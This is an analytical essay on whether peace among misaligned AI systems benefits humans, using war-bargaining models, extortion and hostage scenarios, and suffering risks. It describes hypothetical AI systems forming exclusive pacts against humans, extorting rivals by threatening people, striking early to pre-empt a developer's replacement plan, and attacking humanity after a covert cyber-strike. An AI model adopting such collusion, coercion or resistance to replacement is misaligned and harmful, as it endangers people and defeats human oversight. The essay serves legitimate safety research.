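# Whether reducing conflict among misaligned AI systems is good for humanity

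## What counts as conflict, rivalry and peace between AI systems

Cooperative AI research tries to make AI systems better at reaching and keeping agreements, both with people and with one another. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) set out a research programme for the field and grouped the skills it aims to develop into four kinds: understanding what other agents want and can do, communicating with them credibly, making commitments, and building institutions such as norms and legal systems. The field takes the agents' goals as given. A separate line of work, alignment research, tries to give AI systems the goals that their developers and users intend.

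Because of this separation, a method that lets two AI systems check each other's promises works just as well if neither system has goals that anyone would endorse. If alignment research fails and several powerful systems pursue goals that no person chose, the method may keep them from going to war and so spare the people who would have died in the fighting. But it may also help the systems combine against those same people, so it is unclear whether the method would be good for humanity.

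Dafoe and colleagues raised a general version of this question in a section on the possible downsides of their own field. Two years later, in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni asked whether work aimed specifically at conflict between AGI systems adds anything to alignment research. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most kinds of mental work at least as well as people.) The last part of their sequence, Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), includes the case in which alignment has already failed. They thought preventing conflict could still be worthwhile then, because it could reduce the chance of outcomes worse than extinction. They noted that better cooperation might also help AI systems collude at human expense, but left that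 risk outside the scope of their analysis.

### Rivalry, conflict and threats

A misaligned system is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would not endorse. A system pursues a goal if it selects actions that bring about certain results, regardless of what happens inside it. Two misaligned systems can be rivals, meaning that their goals compete for the same resources, whether or not they fight. For example, if one works to expand an industrial process and the other to run ever larger computations, both have a use for the same power stations.

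Conflict means settling a rivalry by fighting or doing harm, as in war or sabotage, when some deal would have left every party better off. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) uses the word more broadly. It counts any outcome that could be improved for one agent without making another worse off (an outcome off the Pareto frontier), in settings where the agents' interests partly clash and partly agree. That includes lawsuits and overfished lakes as well as wars. The narrower definition better fits the worry about human bystanders, but both definitions count only losses to the agents involved, not effects on anyone else.

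A threat is a declared intention to harm another party unless it complies. Some threats only forecast what the threatener would have reason to do anyway, as when a system announces that it will defend its data centres if attacked. Extortion, by contrast, is a demand backed by a threat that the threatener would have no reason to carry out except to gain compliance. Suppose system B demands 10 units of resources from system A and threatens otherwise to wreck 30 units' worth of A's equipment, in an attack that would use up 5 units of B's own resources and gain it nothing. If A refuses, B does best not to attack. A can work this out, so it should refuse.

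The demand is effective because of commitment, which is a promise or threat that its maker has made itself unable or unwilling to break later. If B has committed to attack if A refuses, and A knows this, A loses 10 by giving in and 30 by refusing. But if A has also committed never to give in, B attacks, A loses 30 and B loses 5. Both would have been better off if B had never made the demand. Carrying out a threat like this meets the full definition of conflict.

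Peace also requires commitment, since a deal is worth little if the stronger side can break it next year. One cannot simply give AI systems the tools for peace without the tools for extortion, because both rely on the ability to commit. Dafoe and colleagues observed that commitment makes both promises and threats credible, and wondered whether multilateral devices such as contracts might favour cooperation more than unilateral ones. Hammond and colleagues add that a commitment can protect the party that makes it, as when a government refuses on principle to negotiate with terrorists.

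### The bargaining range

The standard argument that a better deal was available comes from the study of war between states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) started from the fact that war causes losses. Whatever the final outcome, both sides would have done better to agree on it beforehand and avoid those losses. He then showed that, under fairly weak assumptions, there are always deals that both sides prefer to war.

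His own illustration carries over directly to AI systems. Let two systems, A and B, contest 100 units of resources. Each would win a war half the time, the winner takes everything, and fighting costs each side 20 units. The expected value of war to each is

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 − 20 = 30.

So any split that gives each side more than 30 is better for both than fighting. In whole units, A can get anything from 31 to 69, with B getting the rest. In general, set the whole stake at 1 and write *p* for A's chance of winning, *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> for the damage war does to each side, and *x* for A's share in a deal. A prefers the deal if *x* is greater than *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub>, and B prefers it if *x* is less than *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The bargaining range lies between those two points. Its width is *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, the total damage, so a more destructive war leaves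 more room for a deal.

The range also shows why ending conflict does not end rivalry. If A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 80% and the costs stay the same, war is worth 60 to A and nothing to B, so A's share in any acceptable deal lies between 60 and 100. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay that applies Fearon's reasoning to states racing to build superhuman AI, gives the rule of thumb that a negotiated split roughly follows military strength. Even without a war, each system still wants the other's share and has reason to improve its odds of winning one, because every ten percentage points move both ends of the range by ten units.

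Outsiders who can shift those odds may obtain concessions in return. Leverage is the power to obtain such concessions because others need one's help or fear one's opposition. In this model, outsiders keep their leverage during peace as long as war remains possible. They lose it when the two systems merge their goals or bind themselves so firmly that neither needs an ally anymore.

How much of this holds for AI systems depends on whether they meet Fearon's three assumptions. First, there is a true probability that a given side would win, and the sides know that it exists, even if their estimates of it differ. Second, the sides are not risk-seeking, so half the stake for certain is at least as good to them as a coin toss for all of it. Third, the stake is divisible. The first assumption seems safe enough. Fearon defended the second by arguing that state leaders normally want to keep their territory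 and power, and he could name only Hitler as a possible exception. No such record exists for misaligned systems, and a goal that training produced by accident could well be all-or-nothing.

Two systems may still be able to bargain when the stakes can't be divided. Suppose each needs at least 75 of the 100 units in dispute to achieve anything it values, so no fixed split will satisfy both. They could toss a coin for all 100, which gives each the same odds as a war and saves the 20 units that would be lost in the war. Fearon mentions that Mafia dons apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families and so avoided damaging internal wars. But the loser of the toss must accept the result, which is why Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are fundamentally a commitment problem. A spiteful preference, a desire to see another party's goals frustrated for its own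 sake, is harder to bargain around, because every unit one side gains counts as a loss to the other. Fearon set aside the analogous case of states that enjoy fighting.

So a deal usually exists, but the parties may fail to find it or keep it, mainly because of hidden information and broken promises.

### When part of the stake is in human hands

Fearon's model has two players. Suppose people also hold 40 of the 100 units, in the form of farmland, power plants and the computers they still control. The two AI systems hold the other 60 between them, and people are too weak to defend their 40 against either system. If the systems fight for everything, the winner takes all 100 units, and war is still worth 30 to each system.

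The systems could avoid this war in at least two ways. They could take the 40 units that humans hold and split the whole evenly, 50 each. This is an exclusive pact, a peace between AI systems made at the expense of humans. Or they could take only two of those units, leaving 31 for each system and 38 for people. This is an inclusive settlement, whose terms also protect humans. Whether a peace is inclusive or exclusive depends on its terms, not on whether people helped negotiate it or whether the systems are hostile to them.

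| Outcome | System A | System B | Humans | Spent on fighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War for all 100 units | 30 (expected) | 30 (expected) | 0 | 40 |
| War for the systems' own 60 units | 10 (expected) | 10 (expected) | 40 | 40 |
| Exclusive pact | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Inclusive settlement | 31 | 31 | 38 | 0 |

Both peace outcomes are efficient, meaning that nothing is wasted and nobody could gain without somebody else losing. Both are also better for the two systems than either war. But one leaves people nearly everything they had and the other leaves them nothing, so we can't tell how people fare just from knowing that two AI systems have reached an efficient deal. The resources for protecting people could come from what the systems save by not fighting. Avoiding the first war saves 40 units, so the systems could let people keep anything less than that and still do better than they would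 by fighting. They would do better still with the pact, unless people have something to offer or withhold.

The second row matters for the comparison with war. The systems may be so occupied with fighting each other that they leave the human holdings alone, in which case people keep 40 units while the fighting lasts. The pact leaves people with 40 fewer units than that war but with the same resources as the first war, though how many people die, and how, may still differ. The same pact can therefore be bad or good for humans, depending on which war it replaces.

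Dafoe and colleagues wrote that better cooperation benefits those who cooperate but may harm those they leave out. They gave human examples: criminals who trade through the darkweb and its reputation systems, bidders who rig an auction, and firms that fix prices. They also pointed out that a game of pure conflict almost always has only two players, because a third player usually gives some pair a chance to cooperate, "if only against the third player". Societies forbid many kinds of cooperation because of the harm to outsiders. Competition between firms, for example, protects customers, who have no say in the firms' decisions, and an agreement to stop competing removes that protection.

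In law, such an agreement is collusion. Hammond and colleagues extend the term to unwanted cooperation between AI systems, including cases where the systems have no conflict to resolve because they are "jointly misaligned". Ordinary collusion tends to be secret, but an exclusive pact would need secrecy only while people could still break it up.

Despite these worries, Dafoe and colleagues hypothesized that large and broadly distributed gains in cooperative skill tend to be beneficial on the whole. They gave three arguments, none of which transfers easily to misaligned systems. The first is that the gains to those who cooperate will often outweigh the harm to those who do not. This is true in the table, where moving from the second war to the exclusive pact means the systems gain 80 units between them and people lose 40. But the total is positive because it includes the systems' gains, which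 the people in the example have no reason to count.

The second argument is that skill in coercion comes along with skill in cooperation, but if everyone improves at threats, the improvements largely cancel, much as two chess players who both train stay about level. This holds between the two AI systems, but not between them and people who have not had the training. The third argument is historical. Larger cooperative structures, from multicellular organisms to modern states, seem to have done better than smaller, rivalrous ones, so better cooperation may favour wider inclusion. This is some evidence about those whom the larger structure took in, but much weaker evidence about those it had no use for. The hypothesis may well be true of a world in which people and their AI systems all become better at cooperating. But it depends mainly on the proviso that the skill is "broadly distributed",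 which probably fails in a world of powerful misaligned systems.

### Three meanings of "good for humanity"

Counting resources is a crude way to measure how people fare, and much disagreement about peace between AI systems comes from treating different measures as the same.

The simplest measure is human survival, which might require very little. If 5 units out of 100 were enough to feed everyone, a pact that took 35 of the 40 units that humans hold would pass this test. A more demanding measure is that people keep a decisive say over the future, so that the large choices about what happens on Earth and beyond it remain theirs. The same pact would fail this test. Even a human share of 38 might fail if people hold it only because the AI systems have agreed to tolerate them and could change that agreement at any time.

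The third measure is whether less suffering occurs. People who work on suffering risks, or s-risks, put this first. These are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history, whether by humans, animals or artificial minds, if such minds can suffer. Clifton and colleagues' concern about outcomes worse than extinction falls under this measure. Extortion between powerful systems might lead to such an outcome, since a system trying to pressure a rival may threaten whatever that rival is trying to protect.

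An outcome can do well on one of the three measures and badly on another. Human extinction is the worst result for survival, but it may involve less suffering than a long war in which populations are held hostage. If two cooperating systems ruled over a confined humanity, people would survive, perhaps even in comfort, but they would permanently lose the decisive say over their future. An intervention that made extortion rarer and an exclusive pact more likely would reduce suffering but weaken human control, and its effect on survival would depend on whether the systems had any reason to keep people alive.

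## Why misaligned systems might fight, and how that would harm people

The usual reason for wanting peace between misaligned systems is that people would get hurt if they fought. This argument from collateral harm has four premises:

1. Misaligned systems would sometimes fight one another.
2. The fighting would damage things that people depend on.
3. People could not get out of the way.
4. The peace that replaced the fighting would be no worse for people in other respects.

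If all four premises hold, people are better off when the systems make peace. The last depends on whether the peace is an inclusive settlement or an exclusive pact. The other three concern how such wars would start and how the systems would fight them.

Nobody has seen a war between misaligned AI systems, so the case that they would fight rests on theory. Fearon's model implies that both sides would usually do better with some deal than with war, so the theory has to explain why they would fail to reach one. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, the second post in a 2022 sequence he wrote with Martin and DiGiovanni, lists the ways rational agents can end up with an outcome that all of them like less than some alternative. Rational agents here are those that choose whatever does best on average, given their goals and beliefs. Clifton thinks the list leaves out only a few implausible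 cases. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same theory to a war between humanity and AI systems of roughly human-level power. Some of his reasons for expecting war apply equally to two AI systems, but others depend on differences between AI systems and people.

### Hidden strength

Wars can start because of private information, meaning facts about one side's strength or willingness to fight that the other side doesn't know. Suppose systems A and B contest 100 units of resources, and a war would use up 10 units of each side's resources. A can't tell whether B is weak or strong. A would beat a weak B 80% of the time, so a weak B expects 20 − 10 = 10 from war and will settle for 10. A would beat a strong B only 30% of the time, so a strong B expects 70 − 10 = 60 and will fight if offered less.

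A can play safe by offering 60 and keeping 40. Or it can offer 10. A weak B accepts this and leaves A with 90, while a strong B fights and leaves A with 30 − 10 = 20 on average. If A thinks there is an 80% chance that B is weak, the low offer is worth

0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 20 = 76.

So A makes the low offer and accepts a one-in-five chance of war. It would do the same at any probability above about 29% that its opponent is weak.

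A strong B would like to prevent the war by telling A how strong it is. But a weak B would say the same thing to get a better offer, so A has no reason to believe the claim. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a milder version among AI agents that deal with one another across company boundaries, in which an agent competing for a shared resource misreports how much it needs.

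Goldstein argues that the strength of AI systems is unusually hard to judge. A score on a multiple-choice test can't be converted into a chance of winning a war, the weapons would be new, and there would be no earlier wars to learn from. These problems would also apply to a war between two AI systems. He also considers the reply that uncertainty alone does not cause war, since both sides might be unsure in the same way and still agree on the odds. He expects disagreement mainly because people and AI systems analyse evidence differently and because many people will be overconfident. Two AI systems trained on similar data might agree more closely. However, Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* points out that a system's starting assumptions about others could come from accidents of training, such as the random numbers that initialise a neural network.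 One system might then consider its own threat credible while the other takes it for a bluff.

### Promises that one side could break later

War can also start when each side knows exactly how strong the other is. Suppose A has a 50% chance of winning today, but B is growing faster, and next year A's chance will be only 20%. The stake is still 100 units, and each side still loses 10 by fighting. If A attacks today, it expects 50 − 10 = 40. If A waits, B can expect 80 − 10 = 70 from fighting next year, so B will never leave A more than 30, and A therefore attacks today.

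Fighting today is bad for B too, because war is worth 40 to it now and peace would have given it at least 70 next year. B would gladly promise A 45 units permanently, which would leave both better off than fighting. But next year B could demand some of the 45 back and A would be too weak to refuse, so the promise is worthless unless something binds B to keep it. In general, peace without binding promises can't satisfy A if the fall in its chance of winning, multiplied by the stake, exceeds the two sides' combined war costs. Here the fall is worth 30 units and the costs are 20. If A's chance fell only to 35%, B would be willing to leave it as much as 45 units rather than fight. Peace would then be possible, although A would have to hope that B didn't bargain hard.

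Goldstein lists historical cases that fit this pattern, including Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and gives three reasons to expect large power shifts from AI. AI systems improve predictably with more data and computing power, they sometimes gain new abilities suddenly, and they may speed up the development of their own successors. In a war between AI and humanity, all three favour AI. Between two AI systems, both sides improve, so there is a motive to attack only if one improves faster than the other. One system could quickly pull ahead if it found a better training method. Goldstein cites a later paper in which Fearon argued that rational parties may still be able to avoid war when power shifts gradually, which makes sudden shifts the most dangerous.

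Some deals would themselves shift power. Goldstein's example is the Golan Heights, high ground that would have given whichever side held it a decisive advantage, so no bargain over it was possible. Computing power could be like this for AI systems, because they would use the disputed chips to fight. If B gets 60 of 100 data centres this year, it may be strong enough to demand 80 next year.

Surprise attacks create a related problem. Suppose A and B would each win half the time if both were prepared, but whichever strikes first wins 70% of the time. If each loses 10 by fighting, striking first is worth 60 of the 100 at stake to either system. They can't both get 60, so each has reason to attack under any split, unless it can be sure the other won't move first.

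In a free-for-all among equally strong systems with only one winner, each system's chance of winning falls as the number of contestants grows, from one in four with four contestants to one in eight with eight. Waiting improves a system's odds only if its strength grows faster than its rivals' strength. A slowly improving system may therefore do best to attack early, even at poor odds, and a developer's plan to replace it with a newer version would give it a deadline.

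This picture of a battle royale assumes that only one goal can win. Systems that want the same power stations could divide them instead, even if each would prefer to have them all. A. Nobody, writing under a pseudonym in a speculative essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such agreements would collapse because even if 99% of AGI systems preferred to cooperate, a single one determined to destroy its rivals would force all the others to strike first. This doesn't follow, because the 99% could band together against the aggressor. They would have good reason to, since attacking one another would only make them weaker against it. The argument is more convincing if the aggressor could destroy each of the others before they could respond.

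### Clashing demands and missing limits

The two sides may also fail to settle on the same deal. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war for all of them, and each would lose 10 units by fighting, so both prefer any split that gives A between 40 and 60 to war. If neither has made a commitment, they agree on 50 each. A could instead commit to accepting nothing less than 55. If B is still flexible, it gives in and A gains 5 units. But if B has made the same commitment, they fight and A expects 40, which is 5 less than if it had stayed flexible. A therefore does better to commit if it thinks B is probably flexible. If B reasons in the same way, both commit and they go to war. Clifton calls this miscoordination.

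AI systems could also acquire such commitments without choosing them. A system might reject offers it treats as unfair because doing so protected it from exploitation in training, or because it learned from people who do the same. *Coordination challenges* gives some evidence that people's ideas of fairness depend on their upbringing. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Average offers among Western university students were usually between 42% and 48%, but those in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. If training shapes AI systems' ideas of fairness as upbringing shapes people's, systems from different developers may reject each other's offers. That is far from certain, though, and systems that different companies train on much the same text may have similar standards.

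Goldstein discusses another coordination problem, which affects how far a war spreads. In his example, two sides get 0.4 each if both fight a limited war and 0.1 each if both fight a total war. If only one limits itself, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side does best by matching the other, and both prefer a limited war, but they need a way to settle on the same limits. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that states do this with focal points, which are conspicuous stopping places that each side expects the other to respect, such as a coastline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons.

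Focal points often depend on symmetry, because each side spares the other's civilians partly to protect its own. Goldstein worries that this symmetry would be missing from a war between AI and humanity, since AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory. But two AI systems would be much more like each other. They might well find limits, such as a rule against destroying each other's backup copies, and these might make their wars less destructive for them. Yet they would have no reason to include human lives in those limits if neither system lost anything when people died.

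### Goals that make fighting attractive

So far, both systems have wanted to avoid the costs of war. Clifton also considers conflict-prone preferences, which make those costs seem smaller or the possible winnings seem larger. A risk-seeking system, for example, might value the gamble of war at 60 units rather than its average of 40. Two such systems would each insist on more than 60 units out of 100, so no split could satisfy both. Spiteful preferences have a similar effect. Clifton thinks pure spite is unlikely, but milder versions also shrink the range of acceptable deals, which makes every other cause of war more dangerous.

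Training could produce such preferences by accident. If developers select the agents that score best relative to their opponents, an agent may do well by giving up some of its own points to make an opponent lose more. Clifton compares this to the evolutionary pressures that some biologists think produced spite in animals. He also suggests that an AI system could learn conflict-prone preferences from human data, for example by copying biases that people wouldn't endorse on reflection.

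### Would capable systems find the cheaper deal?

A common objection is that systems clever enough to fight a dangerous war would also be clever enough to avoid it, using tools that states lack. Clifton suggests that an AI system could let a rival inspect a copy of it to see how strong it was and what commitments it had made. Two systems could also jointly build a successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty, which he calls a value handshake. In the power-shift example, such a successor could guarantee A its 45 units next year, because B would no longer be able to demand them back. Hammond and colleagues add that AI systems might make fewer of the misjudgements that worsen human conflicts, because they could consider more possible outcomes and estimate their own uncertainty more accurately.

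*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* objects more broadly, arguing mainly from examples in nature that power-seeking agents with clashing goals overwhelmingly tend to cooperate with, avoid or ignore each other. This is a good reason not to treat war as the normal result of rivalry. But the collateral-harm argument holds even if misaligned systems fight only sometimes. The comparison with nature is also imperfect, because few animals have a rival whose strength could double within a year, as an AI system's rival might.

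Clifton replies to the first objection that capability doesn't remove every cause of war. Early in the development of AGI, systems may learn to start destructive conflicts before they can design successors or inspect one another. Even a system that could build a more transparent successor might delay doing so because a rival could get ahead in the meantime. Some systems may also be so complex that verifying their willingness to fight would require simulations that use a lot of computing power.

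A system that can disclose information may not always want to. Sometimes the ability to prove strength leads every system to disclose. The strongest systems prove their strength, others then take silence as a sign of weakness, so the next strongest prove theirs, and so on. But a system that can't prove its strength without revealing how to defeat its secret weapon may prefer to say nothing. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which a defender does worse on average because an AI knows the defender's type and can reveal it publicly. Once the AI knows the type, it has an incentive to disclose it, so it can't credibly promise to stay silent. The defender would do better if the AI could commit in advance to revealing nothing. Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure, in which copies of the two systems inspect each other privately and report back only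 what the systems need to reach a deal. He thinks that systems able to do this and to make binding commitments would always have a peaceful option.

However, better commitments don't solve the problem of clashing commitments, since a system may have to commit before it knows what the other has done. Clifton notes that a modest improvement in credibility might even increase overall losses by encouraging systems to make more threats, even if perfect credibility would prevent war. *Coordination challenges* imagines a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev in the Cuban Missile Crisis and argues that their intelligence would not have guaranteed a deal, because intelligence doesn't determine which of several reasonable deals two parties should pick. They could agree on a procedure for choosing, as Clifton proposes, but each procedure favours one side or the other, so they would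 have to bargain over the procedure as well.

Misaligned systems therefore seem most likely to fight in an early period, when they can do serious damage but are still poor at making treaties. Mature systems that have had time to inspect one another and build joint institutions seem less likely to fight. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how long the early period would last or how likely war would be during it.

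### A long war and a quick strike

How much a war would harm people depends on how the systems fought it. In a long war over power, chips and networks, each system would try to cut off its rival's electricity and communications. Hospitals, water pumps and food warehouses rely on the same grid, and payments run over the same networks. Goldstein points out that data centres may also stand inside cities, so there may be no way to attack the AI systems in them without killing many people. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) warns that advanced AI could make cyberattacks on rival agents cheaper and deny them resources on a large scale. *Coordination challenges* compares the worst case to the Cold War, and considers nuclear war the best possible outcome if such a standoff were badly handled.

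The systems would have little reason to count these losses. If each system would lose 10 units in a war and people would lose 50, two systems indifferent to people would weigh only their own combined loss of 20 when deciding whether to fight. This makes war more likely than it would be if people had a say.

The damage would have some limits, though. A system fighting for power stations would rather capture than destroy them, and it might need people to run them. Goldstein notes that biological weapons may be useless against AI systems. If so, two systems at war would have no reason to start a pandemic, unless one wanted to kill the people who supplied and repaired the other.

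A. Nobody describes a very different kind of war, in which one AGI secretly maps another's processors, power supply and backups, then destroys them all at once, mainly by cyberattack. The attack could take seconds. People would see only that an advanced AI system had stopped working, perhaps along with some infrastructure failures or unexplained spikes in electricity use, and researchers would attribute it to a technical fault. If misaligned systems fight this way, collateral harm could be very small.

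But the attack works only if the attacker finds every copy. The essay says this would be difficult against a system spread over many locations, and suggests that the attacker might wait until it was certain. An attacker that feared falling behind might not be able to wait. An attacker might also misjudge its target. In the example of hidden strength, A goes to war only when B turns out to be strong, and then A usually loses. A war that starts this way is more likely than most to last longer than the attacker planned. Quick strikes are more plausible when one system is far ahead and well informed, and long wars are more plausible when the two are close in strength or have misjudged each other.

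The essay also predicts that the winner would attack humanity next, because people could build another rival. Even if this is right, it doesn't support the argument from collateral harm, because the people who died would be victims of a deliberate attack rather than bystanders in a war between AI systems. Two systems at peace might also have the same reason to attack.

### Whether people could get out of the way

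In wars between states, civilians can often flee to a region that neither side wants. Goldstein explains that armies also tend to lose strength as they move further from home, which protects distant countries. Distance is almost no obstacle to a cyberattack, so it would protect people much less in a conflict between two AI systems. People might also have no warning if the systems made decisions in fractions of a second. If the conflict cut off electricity, humanity could not feed today's population, even though it lived without electricity for most of its history.

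Still, this premise is partly within human control. People could build data centres away from cities, keep manual controls for water and power, and store food and medicine. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that a war between AI and humanity could stop at a border. Separate territory could also keep people away from a war between AI systems, if those systems no longer relied on human power grids and factories. These measures would help in a short or limited war, but less in a long one over the world's electricity, and hardly at all against nuclear weapons. They also wouldn't protect people whom the systems attacked deliberately.

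### When people make useful hostages

People face a different kind of danger if one system threatens them to put pressure on another. Suppose B threatens to destroy a city unless A hands over 10 units. If A is indifferent to people and doesn't need them, it loses nothing by refusing, so B has no reason to make the threat.

Now suppose A is partly aligned, so it cares somewhat about people and considers losing the city as bad as losing 30 units. It would rather give up 10 units, so the threat may work. The threat may also work if A doesn't care about people but needs the city's engineers to run its power plants and couldn't replace them for less than 30 units. So people are useful hostages only if the threatened system values them or needs them. A would no longer need the engineers once machines could do their work, but it could keep caring about people for as long as it exists.

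A partly aligned system may therefore attract threats against people that an indifferent one would not. These threats can harm people even when the system gives in. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that a threatener may carry out part of a threat to show that it is serious, in this case by killing some of the hostages. It also describes an argument that a threatener can benefit from being worse at predicting its opponent. If A can predict B perfectly, B can commit to its threat to destroy the city, knowing that A will see the commitment. A more capable system that cares about people could therefore be open to extortion by a cruder one.

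A could commit to refusing all such demands, but if B didn't believe it, or had already made its own commitment, B would destroy the city. Clifton mentions a possible safeguard called a surrogate goal, which is a harmless goal added to a system and meant to draw threats away from its original goals. For example, A would treat a threat to simulate clouds as seriously as a threat to kill people, so B could make the harmless threat instead.

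Partial alignment would also give people some protection. A system that values people has a reason to avoid fighting near them, to shelter them and to give up resources to keep them safe. If both systems valued people, neither would want to destroy a city, and each would be less likely to believe the other's threats to do so. The danger is greatest when one system cares about people and its rival doesn't.

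How much protection people would get depends on what the system values. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an essay published alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a powerful AI with many humanlike preferences could still cause a catastrophe if it lacked an important one. Such a system might do little for people and still care about them enough that a rival could threaten them to gain leverage over it. In *Hyperexistential separation*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that a system built to pursue an exact description of human values is close in design to one that pursues the opposite, and so carries a risk of outcomes worse than death that a system filling the universe with paperclips does not.

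## Conflict after humans have lost power

The argument from collateral harm assumes that there are people left to protect. Some researchers think conflict among misaligned systems would matter even if the systems had already taken over and people had died out or lost all influence over events, because the systems' wars and the threats they carried out could still cause suffering. The victims might be surviving people, animals or digital minds (minds that run on computers).

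Powerless people couldn't stop such a war. They would have to make it less likely beforehand, by influencing the systems while they still could.

### Suffering risks

Althaus and Gloor (2016) give the usual definition of suffering risks, which DiGiovanni quotes in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*: "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". In *S-risk FAQ*, Baumann (2017) explains that "significant" means relative to all the suffering one expects in the future. He also gives an absolute definition, suffering that vastly exceeds all suffering on Earth so far. If trillions of beings will live in the future, the suffering from a catastrophe could meet the absolute definition and still be a small part of the expected total.

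Baumann distinguishes s-risks from existential risks, which would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. An empty universe would be an existential catastrophe without any suffering, while a flourishing civilisation that relied on suffering computer programs might involve an s-risk without an existential catastrophe. Baumann classes uncontrolled AI as both, but this depends on what the AI does. If it killed everyone and ran factories that felt nothing, the result would be closer to the empty universe.

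Conflict could cause suffering deliberately or as a side effect. DiGiovanni points out that systems may do harm as a tactic when they fail to reach a compromise, even if none of them wants harm for its own sake. For example, system B might threaten to create a million suffering minds, and carry out the threat when system A, which cares about such minds, refuses to give in. As for side effects, Baumann suggests that an AI might predict how people would act in a conflict by simulating them in such detail that the simulated people could suffer.

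However, peaceful systems could also cause suffering as a side effect. DiGiovanni's examples include digital minds forced to work and detailed simulations of evolution for scientific research. If two systems save 40 units of resources by not fighting, they can spend them on such projects. So peace reduces suffering only if the war would have caused more suffering than the systems cause with the resources they save.

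DiGiovanni acknowledges two general reasons to think s-risks are very improbable: there is no direct evidence for them, and most intelligent agents have goals other than increasing suffering. But agents can cause suffering without wanting it, as factory farming shows. People killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat from 1970 onwards, and about 70 billion a year by 2020. Factory farming is a useful precedent for suffering as a side effect, but it provides little evidence about how often powerful systems would carry out threats.

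Whether a future with such suffering would be worse than extinction depends on both values and facts. Baumann describes a proposal by David Althaus that uses two ratios: how much happiness it takes to make up for a unit of suffering, and how much suffering the future will contain per unit of happiness. If the product of the two is above 1, the future is worse than an empty universe. Someone who sets the first ratio at 3 and expects a human future to contain one unit of suffering for every ten of happiness gets 0.3, so they prefer that future to an empty universe. If a future run by warring systems contained two units of suffering for each unit of happiness, the same person would get 6 and prefer an empty universe. Someone who gave happiness and suffering equal weight would get 2 and agree. People with quite different moral views could therefore agree about a future with little happiness,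 if they also agreed about the facts.

### Why the systems' own losses may not matter to us

Many people are not troubled by war between misaligned systems. Suppose one system wants to fill the galaxy with paperclips and another wants to fill it with staples. If the staple maker destroys the paperclips, people lose nothing, because they had no use for a galaxy of paperclips. The same is true if the two systems ruin each other. On this view, even carrying out a threat is harmless, because the worst anyone can do to a paperclip maker is reduce the number of paperclips.

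This objection is largely right about goals. Lukas Finnveden reaches a similar conclusion in *Project Ideas* (2024), an essay for Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. He asks which traits we should want AI systems to have if we can't align them. One possibility is traits that make them better at dealing with other powerful actors, leaving those actors better off by their own standards. The other actors might be humans who still have a realistic chance of prevailing, alien civilisations, or other misaligned systems on Earth. Finnveden thinks the case for caring about the values of other misaligned systems is weaker than the case for humans or aliens.

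Finnveden gives two reasons for caring about aliens. One is that some may have values that overlap substantially with ours. The other is evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that if the universe is big enough, our decision to cooperate is evidence that similar agents far away will do the same. He doesn't dismiss other misaligned systems entirely, because some of them might also share some of our values or care a little about humanity. His ranking is about whose goals we have reason to promote, and it doesn't imply that suffering matters less if a misaligned system causes or feels it.

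A war between AI systems over paperclips might involve an enormous amount of suffering or none, because a system's goal can fail without anyone feeling anything, and a being can suffer even if no powerful system cares whether it does.

A war between two misaligned AI systems could involve suffering in several ways. The losing system might itself feel something like distress. Either system might use sentient beings (those capable of feeling) as workers, or simulate them to test its plans. Or one system might care about sentient beings, which would give its rival a reason to threaten them, but then that system's goals would not be wholly unrelated to ours. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) partly concedes the objection that conflict between wholly misaligned systems matters little. It says that conflict between AIs can greatly reduce the value of the future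 when at least one is aligned enough that the AIs don't simply ignore human preferences anyway. If both systems are wholly indifferent to sentient beings, the reason to worry about their wars is that the systems themselves, or the beings they use, might suffer.

That case depends on several assumptions about sentience, including that some digital minds can suffer, which DiGiovanni describes as philosophically controversial. Baumann defends the possibility by imagining a brain whose neurons are replaced one by one with computer chips that do the same job. It seems odd that the brain would stop feeling at some point along the way. He adds that many popular theories of consciousness, such as global workspace theory, allow for artificial sentience in principle. But even if a brain made of chips can suffer, a program that plans cyberattacks may not be able to.

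The systems must also have a reason to create minds that suffer, or at least no easy way to avoid creating them. DiGiovanni is unsure whether one could design digital workers that suffer little or not at all. If this is easy, he says, vast suffering from digital labour is unlikely by default. Finally, the war has to make things worse than peace would. If computers can't suffer, people and animals still could, but there would be far fewer victims unless biological life had spread beyond Earth.

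### Changing how misaligned systems fight

In the third post of their 2022 sequence, Clifton and colleagues argue that alignment may not be necessary to prevent conflict, because developers might manage to make a system less prone to conflict even if its goals turned out wrong. They also argue that alignment is not enough. Two aligned systems might still start a war that their overseers would have rejected, if the systems were bad at cooperating or misunderstood what their overseers wanted, and if consulting the overseers also failed to prevent it.

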